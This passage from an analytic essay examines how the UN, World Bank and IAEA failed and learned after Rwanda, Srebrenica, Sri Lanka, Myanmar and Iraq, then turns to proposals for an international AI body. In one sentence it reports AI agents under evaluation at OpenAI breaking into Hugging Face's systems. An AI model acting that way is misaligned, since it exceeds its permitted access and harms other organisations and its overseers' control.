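People can also be at fault without having changed the outcome. If the Council would have refused to act on the January warning anyway, Annan and Riza's silence made no difference to how many people died, but they still denied the Council a decision that belonged to it. One small country's refusal to send troops probably changed very little, yet that country shares responsibility for the shortage that many such refusals created. Moral responsibility depends on what people knew, what they could have done and what duties they had.

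An organization can take on duties that its mandate doesn't mention. Thousands of Rwandans gathered at UN posts because they expected the soldiers to protect them. The inquiry found evidence that when the soldiers left, some of these people were in greater danger than if they had never trusted the soldiers. Letting people rely on protection and then withdrawing it is worse than never offering it. The inquiry concluded that the UN must be ready for the expectations its presence creates.

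It is less obvious that an organization can be morally responsible, as distinct from the people in it, because it has no conscience and blaming it may let individuals off. But some wrongs are hard to assign to individuals. When the UN flew its foreign civilian staff out of Rwanda, it left their Rwandan colleagues behind because its rules did not allow the evacuation of local employees. The officials who applied the rule may have had no part in writing it. The UN, however, could review and change its rules, as it later did when it allowed local staff to move to safer parts of their country. That seems enough to hold the organization responsible for keeping the old rule, though it doesn't excuse any official who saw the danger and said nothing.

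"The UN" can mean either the Secretariat or the member states acting together, and an apology from one may not cover the other. The inquiry wanted clear apologies from both the organization and the states concerned.

### What each answer implies for reform

If culture is the main problem, reformers should change whom the organization hires, what it rewards and who checks its work, but governments may struggle to impose these changes. Bradford and colleagues argue that states design organizations to protect themselves from one another, and that the same rules later protect the staff. For instance, a consensus rule lets a state block decisions it dislikes, but it also lets any state stop the others from reining in the secretariat.

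If governments are the main problem, giving them more control would make matters worse. Lall recommends protecting the staff's independence through working partnerships with outside groups, because formal guarantees have done little to protect it. Lall also favours public access to documents, independent evaluation and ways for people to complain when a project harms them. These measures are worth having whether the culture or the member states are mainly to blame, since they bring in outside information without letting any single government direct the staff.

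Neither set of reforms deals fully with officials who drop a proposal because they expect a refusal. An organization could address this by requiring its staff to send the members the field's original request along with headquarters' recommendation. Under that rule, the Council might still have refused the 48 observers, but it would have had to make the decision itself.

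## Do international organizations learn from their failures?

Since 1999 the UN has commissioned several candid inquiries into its own disasters. Each recommended reforms, and later inquiries found some of the same faults. Whether the UN has failed to learn depends partly on what counts as learning. A new reporting rule, for example, helps only if officials still follow it in the next crisis.

### What counts as learning

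An organization learns when its staff change what they do because they have changed their minds about what works. For example, Angola held an election in September 1992, with UN observers, before the two sides had disbanded their armies. The losing side went back to war. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali concluded that Mozambique, which had just signed its own peace agreement, should not vote until its armies had demobilized. The election took place in October 1994, a year late, and the war did not resume.

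Organizations can also appear to learn when they collect lessons that nobody uses, adopt new language but carry on as before, or change their conduct to satisfy critics without changing any belief. In *When Knowledge Is Power* (1990), the political scientist Ernst Haas used "adaptation" to describe an organization changing its methods or taking on new tasks without questioning the beliefs behind them. He reserved "learning" for cases in which officials and governments re-examine those beliefs and redefine the problem. By that demanding standard, Mozambique might count only as adaptation, because the UN changed the order of the steps but still expected an election to complete the peace.

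It can be hard to tell whether an organization has learned or only adapted. After fierce criticism of the forced return of refugees from Tanzania, UNHCR gave up the idea that it could take part in returns without refugees' consent. Its officials may have decided the idea was wrong, or they may only have wanted the criticism to stop. If they were only adapting, the old practice is likely to return once the critics lose interest.

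Benner, Mergenthaler and Rotmann (2011), in *The Evolution of Organizational Learning in the UN Peace Operations Bureaucracy*, define learning as a process in which staff use knowledge to question and change an organization's rules and, through them, its practice. They don't require the lesson to be correct, which is sensible because organizations can learn the wrong thing. For example, after the deaths in Somalia in 1993, UN officials revised their beliefs about the use of force and acted on the new beliefs in Rwanda.

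### Srebrenica and the Brahimi report

In the early 1990s the UN's peacekeeping officials were used to improvising. According to Benner and colleagues, they valued "constructive ambiguity" because vague instructions left them room to manoeuvre between governments. They disliked written procedures for the same reason, and feared that the UN's opponents would use any self-criticism against it. The peacekeeping department's leaders began setting up a Lessons Learned Unit in 1993, and it opened in April 1995 with a head and one research assistant.

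Three months later, Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica, one of the UN's safe havens. Prince Zeid Ra'ad Zeid al-Hussein, a Jordanian diplomat who had worked for the UN mission in Bosnia, proposed an internal investigation. Senior officials resisted, so he and the ambassadors of Bosnia and Croatia built public pressure until the General Assembly asked for a report.

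Kofi Annan, by then Secretary-General, put his chief of staff, Iqbal Riza, in charge of the report. In 1994 Riza had signed the cables that refused Dallaire permission for the weapons raid in Rwanda. He gave the research to two young officials who had served in the Balkans, David Harland and Salman Ahmed. Senior peacekeeping officials fought their draft line by line, but Riza and another senior official, John Ruggie, protected Harland and Ahmed. The published report admitted that the UN had failed "through error, misjudgment and an inability to recognize the scope of evil".

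The Rwanda inquiry followed a month later. In March 2000 Annan asked Lakhdar Brahimi, a former Algerian foreign minister, to lead a panel on the future of peacekeeping. The panel found that headquarters did not routinely record lessons, that new staff received no comprehensive training and that many manuals were half finished. It recommended that peacekeepers who witnessed attacks on civilians presume they had authority to stop them, and that the Secretariat tell the Security Council what it needed to know, not what it wanted to hear.

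The Brahimi report led to real changes. When the UN took over the administration of Kosovo and East Timor in 1999, its staff had almost no written guidance on running a territory. A decade later, UN staff had a small library of guidance and could share what they had learned with colleagues in other missions. But progress was slow. In a 2004 survey of almost 600 field staff, half said that a lack of guidance made them reinvent the wheel "very often" or "all the time", and only 28 percent had received any written instructions.

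Harland, who by then ran the renamed lessons unit, realized that better studies would not help much if the people planning missions saw no reason to read them. From 2005 he and his colleagues tried to connect the studies to official guidance, training and evaluation. Member states gave less money and attention to training and evaluation, and many lessons that the UN had formally adopted never reached the field. The UN's (2026) organizational learning policy for its peace departments still includes templates for reviews and lessons-learned studies, so the system exists, but the policy does not show that anyone changes course because of it.

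Peacekeeping practice can lag far behind the UN's stated commitment to protect civilians. Since 1999 the Security Council has regularly authorized peacekeepers to protect civilians by force. Yet the UN's internal auditors found that missions had responded immediately to only 101 of the 507 attacks on civilians they examined from 2010 to 2013. Some of the other attacks may have been too far away for troops to reach. In December 2013, however, the UN mission in South Sudan opened its bases to tens of thousands of civilians fleeing a new civil war, whereas in 1994 the UN's Belgian troops had left behind the people sheltering with them at a Kigali school. This contrast does not establish that the inquiries caused the change.

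### Sri Lanka, 2008–2009

In the last months of Sri Lanka's civil war, fighting between the government and the rebel Tamil Tigers trapped at least 360,000 civilians in a shrinking area in the north. Many died from shelling, illness and starvation. The UN had no peacekeepers there. The main job of its country team, a group of UN agencies under a resident coordinator, was development.

Charles Petrie, a former UN official, led an internal review of the UN's actions in Sri Lanka. *Report of the Secretary-General's Internal Review Panel on United Nations Action* (Petrie, 2012) describes an "institutional culture of trade-offs" in its conclusions, which Sri Lanka Brief's *UN Internal Review* reproduces. Senior staff thought they had to keep quiet about the government's attacks to get aid to the victims. Some did not think preventing the killing of civilians was their responsibility, and their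 superiors at headquarters did not tell them otherwise.

Petrie's panel argued that the UN had enough different agencies and mandates to press for access and condemn the killing at the same time. That is plausible, but the government might have expelled the aid workers, and nobody can know what would then have happened to the civilians.

The secrecy is harder to defend. UN staff had counted casualties using a method the panel considered rigorous. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2012), the annexes describe efforts by three senior officials to play down the figures. The resident coordinator also excluded his own human rights adviser from key meetings. The panel found that headquarters had told governments what it thought they "wanted to hear" instead of what they needed to know. Brahimi's panel had warned against this twelve years earlier.

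Governments share the blame, as they did in Rwanda. The Security Council was reluctant even to put Sri Lanka on its agenda, and member states did not formally consider the situation until the war ended.

Petrie's panel concluded that the UN had forgotten many of the lessons of the Rwanda inquiry, but many of the officials in Colombo had probably never had to absorb them. The UN is so divided that one department can repeat a mistake after another has learned from it. The reforms after 2000 mainly concerned peacekeeping, and the officials in Colombo worked for development and humanitarian agencies.

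### Human Rights up Front and Myanmar

Ban (2012) promised in *Statement on the Internal Review Panel Report on Sri Lanka* that the UN would learn from its mistakes. Ban Ki-moon, Annan's successor as Secretary-General, had commissioned the review and published it. Petrie's panel had designed its recommendations to be politically feasible and to need no extra money. They included making human rights part of the UN's strategy in every crisis, putting headquarters clearly in charge of the response, and giving member states full information.

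In late 2013 Ban turned these ideas into an initiative called Human Rights up Front. Its message to all staff, including those in development agencies, was that protecting people from serious abuses was part of their job. Departments began to meet regularly to agree early on a strategy for countries where abuses might get worse.

Myanmar was a good test, because the UN country team there again depended on the goodwill of an abusive government. In 2017 the army again drove Rohingya into Bangladesh. Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Guatemalan diplomat Gert Rosenthal to examine the UN's conduct in Myanmar since 2010. Rosenthal found officials split between those who preferred quiet diplomacy, hoping to support the country's transition from military rule, and those who wanted to criticize the government publicly. Nobody settled the argument, so the UN never had a common strategy.

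Human Rights Watch (2019) and 15 other organizations wrote to Guterres about Rosenthal's findings. Human Rights Watch quoted his description of an "obvious dysfunctional performance" and asked for reforms and for individual officials to be held accountable for their part in it, whereas Rosenthal had treated the failure as systemic. It had criticized Petrie's review for the same reason, arguing that the UN could not blame a system without explaining who was responsible for it.

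Myanmar is stronger evidence of a failure to learn than Sri Lanka, because the UN had already adopted a reform meant for teams facing this kind of dilemma. The quarrel between the two camps also closely resembles what Barnett and Finnemore call cultural contestation. Telling everyone that human rights mattered did not settle what to do when the UN might lose its access by speaking out. But the Security Council was divided over Myanmar too, so even a united country team would have lacked the Council's support.

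Like Barnett and Finnemore's cases, this chain of inquiries covers only failures. If Human Rights up Front helped officials calm a crisis elsewhere, nobody would have commissioned an inquiry into it.

### Where lessons get lost

Studies that include successes are a better guide. For their book *The new world of UN peace operations*, Benner and colleagues followed twelve attempts to learn in the decade after the Brahimi report, three each in police assistance, judicial reform, the return of fighters to civilian life, and the coordination of UN agencies within a mission. They counted an attempt as a success only if a small group worked out a lesson, the organization formally adopted it, and staff then changed what they did. The UN did better than the researchers had expected of such a fragmented bureaucracy, though many attempts stalled after formal adoption.

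Some lessons that staff learned in one mission never reached others. In October 1998 a NATO officer in Bosnia ordered an Italian police unit to remove protesters by force, over the objections of its commander. Violence escalated, with casualties among civilians and police. NATO then adopted a rule that during unrest the senior police officer would command all forces, including soldiers, within a marked area called the "blue box", and this worked well in later incidents. Yet the UN and NATO had no such rule in Kosovo when riots broke out there in 2000. They worked one out, but two successive police commissioners needed more than three years to get people to follow it regularly. UN headquarters in New York formally recognized neither lesson at the time.

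A lesson about women in armed groups spread further. Programs for former fighters often overlooked women and girls, some of whom had children from their captivity and no means of supporting them. Officials at the UN's women's fund collected good practices from the field, and European members of the Security Council pressed the Secretariat to act. In 2006 the advice became part of a 700-page set of UN standards. One official called them "beautiful on paper, but extremely hard to implement at the field level", but officials in Haiti and Sudan reported that their programs had begun to take women into account. Judicial reform went less well, although a British-funded study had argued in 2006 that building courts was a political task as well as a technical one.

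In *UN Peacekeeping in Civil Wars* (2008), the political scientist Lise Howard compared ten large operations, including successes in Namibia and Mozambique and failures in Somalia and Rwanda. Missions succeeded where the warring parties consented, the great powers were interested but not too intensely, and staff learned during the mission. For Howard, learning meant that staff gathered information locally, coordinated with one another and adjusted their methods as they went. They could do this best when headquarters left them alone. She found much less learning from one mission to the next.

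Harland and his colleagues favoured more guidance from New York, which is in some tension with Howard's conclusion. The two are compatible if the guidance passes on experience and leaves decisions to the field. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in Howard's cases. Missions can gather information and adjust plans more easily when the warring parties are cooperating, so a mission may learn because it is already succeeding.

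NATO struggles to get officials to report mistakes in the first place. The alliance has a lessons-learned centre in Lisbon, but Heidi Hardt, who interviewed 120 senior NATO officials for *NATO's Lessons in Crisis* (2018), found that they avoided reporting strategic errors through formal channels because they feared for their reputations. Instead, they told trusted colleagues or kept private notes. This preserves some knowledge, but much of it is lost when the officials leave. Hardt relied heavily on officials' accounts of their own habits, which is reasonable because the practice leaves few records.

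### Cancelled projects at the World Bank

The World Bank has one of the most developed systems for learning of any international organization. *Learning in World Bank Lending* (2025), by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, examined whether anyone uses what this system produces, including the completion reports that staff write on their projects. It studied 34 operations in detail and found that teams designing new projects rarely drew on earlier reports. Many staff regarded the reports as an administrative chore. They learned far more from conversations with colleagues, which works well if they know the right person.

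Bank staff learned least from projects that the Bank cancelled or dropped, sometimes after years of preparation. In Iraq, managers urged a team to add a component that the team thought unsuitable, and the Bank later had to drop it. The Bank could record the reasons only in brief notes in the project files and an occasional evaluation. In Nepal, the Bank dropped or cancelled several projects because of political obstacles, but the country team had no way to study the pattern. The Bank therefore collects lessons mainly from projects that survived, much as NASA's engineers mistakenly compared only some of the flights.

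Advice can also come too late to be useful. About a quarter of colleagues' comments on new project ideas arrived on the day of the review meeting or the day before. Teams may also ignore advice that arrives in time. In Panama, reviewers advised a team planning a water project to charge users instead of relying on government subsidies. The team ignored them, and the subsidies never came, which contributed to the project's cancellation.

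The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group believes that weak learning harms projects but acknowledges that nobody has measured how much. Its analysis of the Bank's culture is also only partial. The group has good evidence that staff neglect formal lessons, but much less evidence of how many projects would have turned out better if staff had used them.

### What seems to help

An independent evaluation with a powerful sponsor can at least produce an honest account of a failure. Annan backed the Srebrenica, Rwanda and Brahimi reports. The Brahimi report also had the support of important members of the Security Council. It led to new money and posts, and Jean-Marie Guéhenno, the incoming head of the peacekeeping department, took up its agenda. Ban backed Petrie's review, but its recommendations involved no extra money, and the results were weaker. With so few cases, this evidence is only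 suggestive. Sponsorship may also matter less than persistent follow-up. At the World Bank, evaluators regularly report on whether managers have acted on their advice. In 2024 they were tracking 77 recommendations from 28 evaluations (World Bank Independent Evaluation Group 2024). This makes advice harder to forget, though managers can carry out a recommendation without improving any projects.

Evidence from several organizations supports protecting dissenters, but it consists mostly of case studies and interviews. Without Riza's protection, Harland and Ahmed would probably have had to soften their report. World Bank teams said they got their most useful criticism in early, informal "safe space" meetings, where colleagues could be frank because no decision depended on the outcome. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluating the Knowledge Bank* adds that hierarchy in formal meetings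 tended to limit the exchange of ideas. These findings show what staff found useful, but not whether their projects did better. Protecting dissenters is also not enough to change decisions, since UNHCR headquarters overruled field staff who objected in writing to the returns from Bangladesh.

Staff continuity has the best statistical support. Studies cited by the Bank's evaluators found that projects whose leaders changed more often received lower ratings, though this is a correlation and leaders may also leave projects that are already in trouble. The number of leaders leaving the average Bank project rose from 0.4 a year in 2014 to 1.2 in 2023, which the evaluators called alarming. But most of those who left had a co-leader who stayed on. Departures without such an overlap averaged about 0.1 per project a year and had been stable since 2018. Overlap between leaders may therefore matter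 more than how long each one stays.

The problem is worse in UN missions, where civilian staff in 2009 had on average less than two years of experience in peace operations and almost all were on contracts of a year or less. Staff who are always looking for their next job have a reason to keep useful knowledge to themselves. But long service can also preserve bad habits. At headquarters, the longest-serving officials defended the old culture of improvisation, while much of the pressure for reform came from recent arrivals from the field.

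Outside scrutiny started several of these reforms. The UN investigated Srebrenica because ambassadors forced the issue, and the exposure of Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991 led to changes in nuclear inspections. But scrutiny of small spending decisions makes learning harder. Member states go through the peacekeeping budget line by line, questioning individual posts and travel expenses, which takes up managers' time and leaves them little freedom to reorganize. Fear of hostile governments was also one reason officials avoided self-criticism. Outsiders are more likely to help if they ask what a mission achieved and can see the evidence than if they control its travel budget. This fits the cases, but no study has tested it directly.

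## A technical inspectorate: nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

The inspectorate of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a good test of whether narrow technical bodies are especially prone to insulation, as Barnett and Finnemore's reasoning suggests. States founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to check that nobody turned them to military use. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) notes that people have also suggested the agency as a model for governing AI. For about twenty years, IAEA inspectors carefully checked nuclear material in countries that had renounced nuclear weapons. In 1991 they discovered that one of those countries, Iraq, had a large secret weapons program, part of it on a site they had been visiting twice a year.

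### Checking the accounts

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, rest mainly on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise in the treaty not to acquire them, and to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material they use for peaceful purposes. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, explain how this worked before 1991. The state declared its material and recorded what entered and left each part of a plant. Inspectors checked the records, measured and sampled the material, and used seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. For each area they calculated the material unaccounted for (MUF):

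MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. If a plant handles 5,000 kg of plutonium a year and the overall error is 0.5 percent, a loss of about 25 kg could be mistaken for measurement error.

Inspectors therefore needed to know how large a loss would matter. The IAEA defined a significant quantity as the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear weapon. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors aimed to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month if the material was ready to process into a weapon, and within three months if it was in spent reactor fuel. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, these amounts come from a UN study of the mid-1960s,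 and many people think that a moderately advanced country could now make a bomb with less. But lower thresholds would require more inspections and money.

Because the goal was to account for nuclear material, inspectors concentrated on the countries that had the most of it. Much of the work went to Japan, West Germany and Canada, which had large civilian nuclear industries and gave little cause for concern. IAEA inspectors carried out more than 2,000 inspections worldwide in 1986, according to Grumm's *IAEA safeguards*, while Iraq received two a year. The IAEA had reason to follow a uniform rule. Its statute forbade it to discriminate between members, and an inspectorate that chose its own suspects would have faced constant accusations of political bias.

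### What Iraq hid

Iraq had highly enriched uranium from two suppliers at its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. France had supplied 12.3 kg, which contained about 11.4 kg of uranium-235, less than half a significant quantity. The Soviet Union had supplied fuel for another reactor. The IAEA counted each reactor separately, and since neither held a significant quantity, it considered two visits a year enough. If France had delivered the rest of the fuel it had promised for a larger reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981, the IAEA would have visited every two weeks.

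Fischer objects that a government in a hurry to build a bomb would use all its material, wherever it kept it. Iraq planned to do this in 1991, under a "crash programme" that came to light only in 1995. It meant to wait for an inspection to end and then combine the French and Soviet uranium in a single weapon. If the IAEA had counted all the material in the country together, it would have made at least four visits a year and could have noticed within three months, instead of six, that uranium was missing.

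Iraq's much larger secret program used none of the material Iraq had declared. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), the facilities under inspection took up little more than a quarter of Tuwaitha, and a high earth bank hid much of the rest. On 27 November 1990, nearly four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA correctly announced that it could account for all the safeguarded material (a British minister reported the announcement to Parliament; Hansard, 1990).

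After the Gulf War the Security Council gave inspectors access to any site in Iraq, and governments began to share intelligence. The first team, in May 1991, found wrecked buildings stripped of equipment. In June guards stopped the second team at the gates of a military camp, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit. Their colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying equipment for enriching uranium with giant magnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War.

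In July Iraq admitted to working on three methods of enrichment and to having nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported. In September inspectors seized documents on weapon design, and the Iraqi authorities held the inspectors in a Baghdad parking lot for four days. The head of the UN's special commission on Iraq estimated that the country could have had enough material for a bomb within 12 to 18 months. Weapon designers who studied the documents in 1992 thought Iraq had been at least three years away from its first crude weapon.

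### Was it the inspectors' culture?

*Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture* (Findlay 2021) describes safeguards staff who assumed that no state would build secret nuclear facilities alongside its declared ones, and who saw their job as detecting the diversion of declared material. Many inspectors were engineers, and Findlay thinks they found it more satisfying to measure what was in front of them than to speculate about what might be missing. They were also not officially allowed to base decisions on press reports, foreign intelligence or other outside sources.

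Laura Rockwood, who joined the IAEA as a lawyer in 1985, was surprised that even the legal office believed safeguards covered only declared material. People outside the agency shared this belief. Roger Howsley, who worked for a British nuclear company, once asked his boss why anybody would divert material they had declared. His boss replied, "eventually you'll get to understand what this is all about".

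This fits what Barnett and Finnemore call the irrationality of rationalization, because correct accounts had become the goal, even though the treaty's purpose was to prevent new nuclear weapons. It also fits what they call insulation, because nobody had found a major violation before 1991, and this made the staff confident in a method that could not have detected one like Iraq's. However, Findlay relies heavily on what people remembered years later, and after the scandal they may have overstated their earlier doubts.

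### Or was it the governments?

Rudolf Rometsch, who headed the safeguards department from 1969 to 1978, blamed governments for discouraging inspectors from looking for undeclared facilities. Nearly fifty governments took part in the talks that produced the standard safeguards agreement, and Rometsch recalled that in 1970 these talks created "a sort of dogma for field work—if not a taboo" against such searches. He had an interest in blaming governments, since his department had designed the inspections. But the agreement partly supports his account, because it limited routine inspections to specified points in declared facilities.

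Governments restricted the inspectors in other ways too. A state could reject individual inspectors, and *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* complained that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq since 1976. Governments with spy satellites did not share what they saw. During Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s, Western governments tended to favour Iraq, so they had little reason to press it about its nuclear plans.

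Yet governments had also given the IAEA a much broader task. Under the standard agreement, it had the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards applied to all nuclear material in peaceful use, whether or not the state had declared it. Myron Kratzer, a safeguards veteran, reportedly asked what people didn't get about the word "all". In 1993 Rich Hooper, who was working on reforms, spent two weeks with a long-serving IAEA official trying to find out why inspections had covered only declared material. He concluded that there was no reason and that "it just is that way". Rometsch's recollection suggests that there had been a reason, but that later staff kept to the limit without knowing why.

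### The powers that went unused

The agreements also allowed special inspections. If the IAEA thought a state's information was inadequate, it could ask to inspect any place in the country, including places the state had not declared. It had to consult the state first. If the state refused, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, could order it to admit the inspectors, and could report it to the UN Security Council if it still refused.

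Before the Gulf War, the IAEA never used this power at an undeclared site. Findlay says this was because staff thought states would object. Carlson and colleagues say the IAEA had no specific information about where to look. Both explanations are plausible. The press had speculated about Tuwaitha for years, but Thorne says no hard information was available. If the IAEA had demanded a special inspection because of a rumour and found nothing, it would have had more difficulty demanding another.

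The Secretariat did sometimes confront governments. In 1981 the Director General told the Board that the IAEA could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one reactor in Pakistan and another in India. Both governments eventually accepted extra measures. But these were declared reactors, so the dispute was about whether inspectors could complete the accounts. The staff were evidently willing to embarrass a government over work they considered their job.

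The frequency of visits to Iraq is better evidence against the staff than the lack of special inspections. The IAEA chose to count material reactor by reactor. According to Fischer, counting Iraq's total instead would have allowed between 4 and 12 inspections a year in the early 1980s. The IAEA clearly had room for discretion here, which is the first of the four tests of blame. But more visits would probably not have uncovered the secret program, because inspectors would have gone to the same buildings on the same side of the earth bank.

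Governments seem mostly responsible for the failure to find Iraq's program, because they controlled the intelligence and most of the access. The agency's culture better explains why the IAEA made so little use of the powers it had, and why so few people inside it found this odd.

### From correct to complete declarations

A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Before 1991 inspectors mostly checked correctness. In July 1991 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, told its Board that the agency could find secret activities only if it had information about suspect sites, a clear right to visit them at short notice, and the Security Council's support.

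The Board confirmed in February 1992 that the IAEA could carry out special inspections anywhere in a state with a comprehensive agreement. A year later the IAEA invoked this power in North Korea, where it had found evidence of undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused to admit the inspectors, and the Board found it in breach of its agreement, but the inspectors still did not gain access.

In 1993 the IAEA began a program of reform and divided the proposed measures into those that required new legal authority and those that did not. Under its existing authority, inspectors could arrive unannounced at declared facilities and take environmental samples there, for example by wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Analysts could use outside information, including satellite images. The IAEA had been doing less than its agreements allowed, though some of these measures had not been technically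 possible earlier. According to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021), the Board reaffirmed in 1995 that safeguards should verify that states' declarations are both correct and complete.

Other measures did require new authority. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, which supplements a state's existing agreement. A state that accepts it must report more of its nuclear activities, including related manufacturing and trade, and give inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond its declared facilities. By 2020, 136 states had a protocol in force.

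In 2004 the IAEA argued in its *Bulletin* that such powers would have prevented most of Iraq's secret work at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, since inspectors could have asked to see the other buildings there. But a state has to agree to the protocol, and Iraq might have refused. Inspectors would also still have had to learn about Tarmiya, a separate site where Iraq had its main enrichment plant.

If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity in a state with a protocol, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It then needs fewer routine inspections. At common types of power reactor, the number falls from four a year to one, according to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025).

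Since the mid-2000s the IAEA has also been moving to a state-level approach, in which analysts work out how a particular country could obtain material for a weapon and plan inspections around those routes. Under this approach, they would have considered Iraq's two stocks of uranium together. In 2012 several governments objected that it could produce subjective and politically motivated conclusions, and that the Secretariat had not asked the Board to approve it. Two years later the member states accepted it, on condition that the IAEA kept strictly to existing agreements and consulted the state concerned. The objection was reasonable, because the IAEA had given up some uniformity so that its analysts could use more judgement, and because intelligence from one government about a rival can be wrong or deliberately misleading.

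### Has the IAEA learned?

The IAEA did learn by Ernst Haas's demanding standard, which requires an organization to re-examine the beliefs behind its methods. It stopped assuming that a correct declaration was enough, and acted on the new belief in North Korea before most of the reforms were in place. But the staff did not do this alone. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, says the United States led the international effort to detect secret programs. Governments that had resisted intrusive inspections now wanted more of them, so it is hard to separate what the staff learned from what governments had started to ask for.

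Some old habits remain. At the end of 2018 the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion for 42 of the 53 states that had nuclear facilities, a protocol and no nuclear weapons. It still used the older, facility-by-facility method for the other 11. Findlay thinks the staff's stated values now suit the mission, but that their underlying assumptions are "simply unknown" because nobody has surveyed them thoroughly.

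The way the IAEA distributes its effort is also open to criticism. FDD (2017), a think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, reported that inspectors used complementary access 25 times in Iran in 2016 and 24 times in Japan, although the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion only for Japan. These similar numbers may mean that the IAEA still allocates effort more by the size of a country's nuclear industry than by the risk the country poses. But they leave out routine inspections and do not show how thorough each visit was.

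It is harder to tell whether the new system would detect another secret nuclear program like Iraq's. Inspectors can measure how much declared plutonium they have checked, but not how many secret plants they have missed. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that no simple measure of effectiveness exists.

In 2026 the Additional Protocol is still voluntary, and the IAEA still depends on governments for access and money. Nuclear Policy 101 counts more than 900 facilities under safeguards. By its figures, the inspection budget slightly more than doubled between 1984 and 2019, without adjusting for inflation, while the plutonium and highly enriched uranium under safeguards grew about twentyfold. Checking this growing stock of declared material leaves inspectors less time to search for what states have not declared. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United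 States had bombed its nuclear sites, and inspectors could no longer check its highly enriched uranium.

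## Which failures an insular international AI body would be prone to

Proposals for an international body on artificial intelligence (AI) usually copy an existing organization. An inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check what developers are building. A joint laboratory would be modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre that European states run, and a scientific panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers 49 proposals, including bodies that would coordinate national rules or share out the benefits of AI.

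### What exists in late 2026

Only the scientific panel exists at a global level. The UN General Assembly set it up in August 2025, with 40 independent experts from all regions. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes the panel's first brief on a single topic, which concerns an incident at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

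European countries have agreed to create a public-private European Future AI Lab with more than €1 billion in initial funding, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. They expect it to open in the second quarter of 2027. The lab is meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese companies, so it will resemble CERN more in how it pools money than in what it aims to do.

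Nobody has created an AI inspectorate with worldwide powers, though the idea has prominent supporters. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported one candidate's support for such regulation in September. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that in November Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. The American government has taken a different course. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement mainly on self-regulation.

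### Which of these bodies would be insular?

A body is technically insular if its staff share the same technical training and few outsiders can inspect or judge its work. Most of CERN's scientists are physicists, but its founding convention requires it to publish its results, so physicists elsewhere can look for mistakes. A joint AI laboratory would employ mostly machine-learning researchers and could not publish everything, because others might steal or misuse its models. It would probably be more insular than CERN.

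An inspectorate would have to protect companies' secrets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already faces this problem. In November 2026 it released a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, a leading developer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the study as heavily redacted, and readers can't check the redacted parts. An inspectorate would also recruit from a small profession, so many of its staff would have worked for the companies they inspected, or would hope to.

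The UN panel is much less insular. It publishes its findings, and one of its two chairs, Maria Ressa, is a journalist. It faces greater dangers than insularity. *International AI Institutions* cites researchers who expect such panels to struggle to get data from companies. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the former UN negotiator Tony Oweke warns that a panel loses authority if it fails to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

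### A vague mission and weak feedback

An AI inspectorate would have a vague mission, weak feedback and strong professionalism, the three conditions that Barnett and Finnemore think make pathologies worse.

"Safe" could mean that a model won't help anybody make a biological weapon, that people can always switch it off, or that it gives patients accurate advice. A model could be safe in one sense and dangerous in another. Developers' own rules don't settle what counts as safe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to release a model with dangerous capabilities once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, so somebody still has to decide what is sufficient.

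An unclear mandate hampered the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France led from 2020. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) reports that the partnership's experts expected to recommend policies, while several governments insisted that it supply only practical tools. The experts became frustrated and produced little of use. An uncertain budget also led to frequent staff turnover. In 2024 the partnership merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

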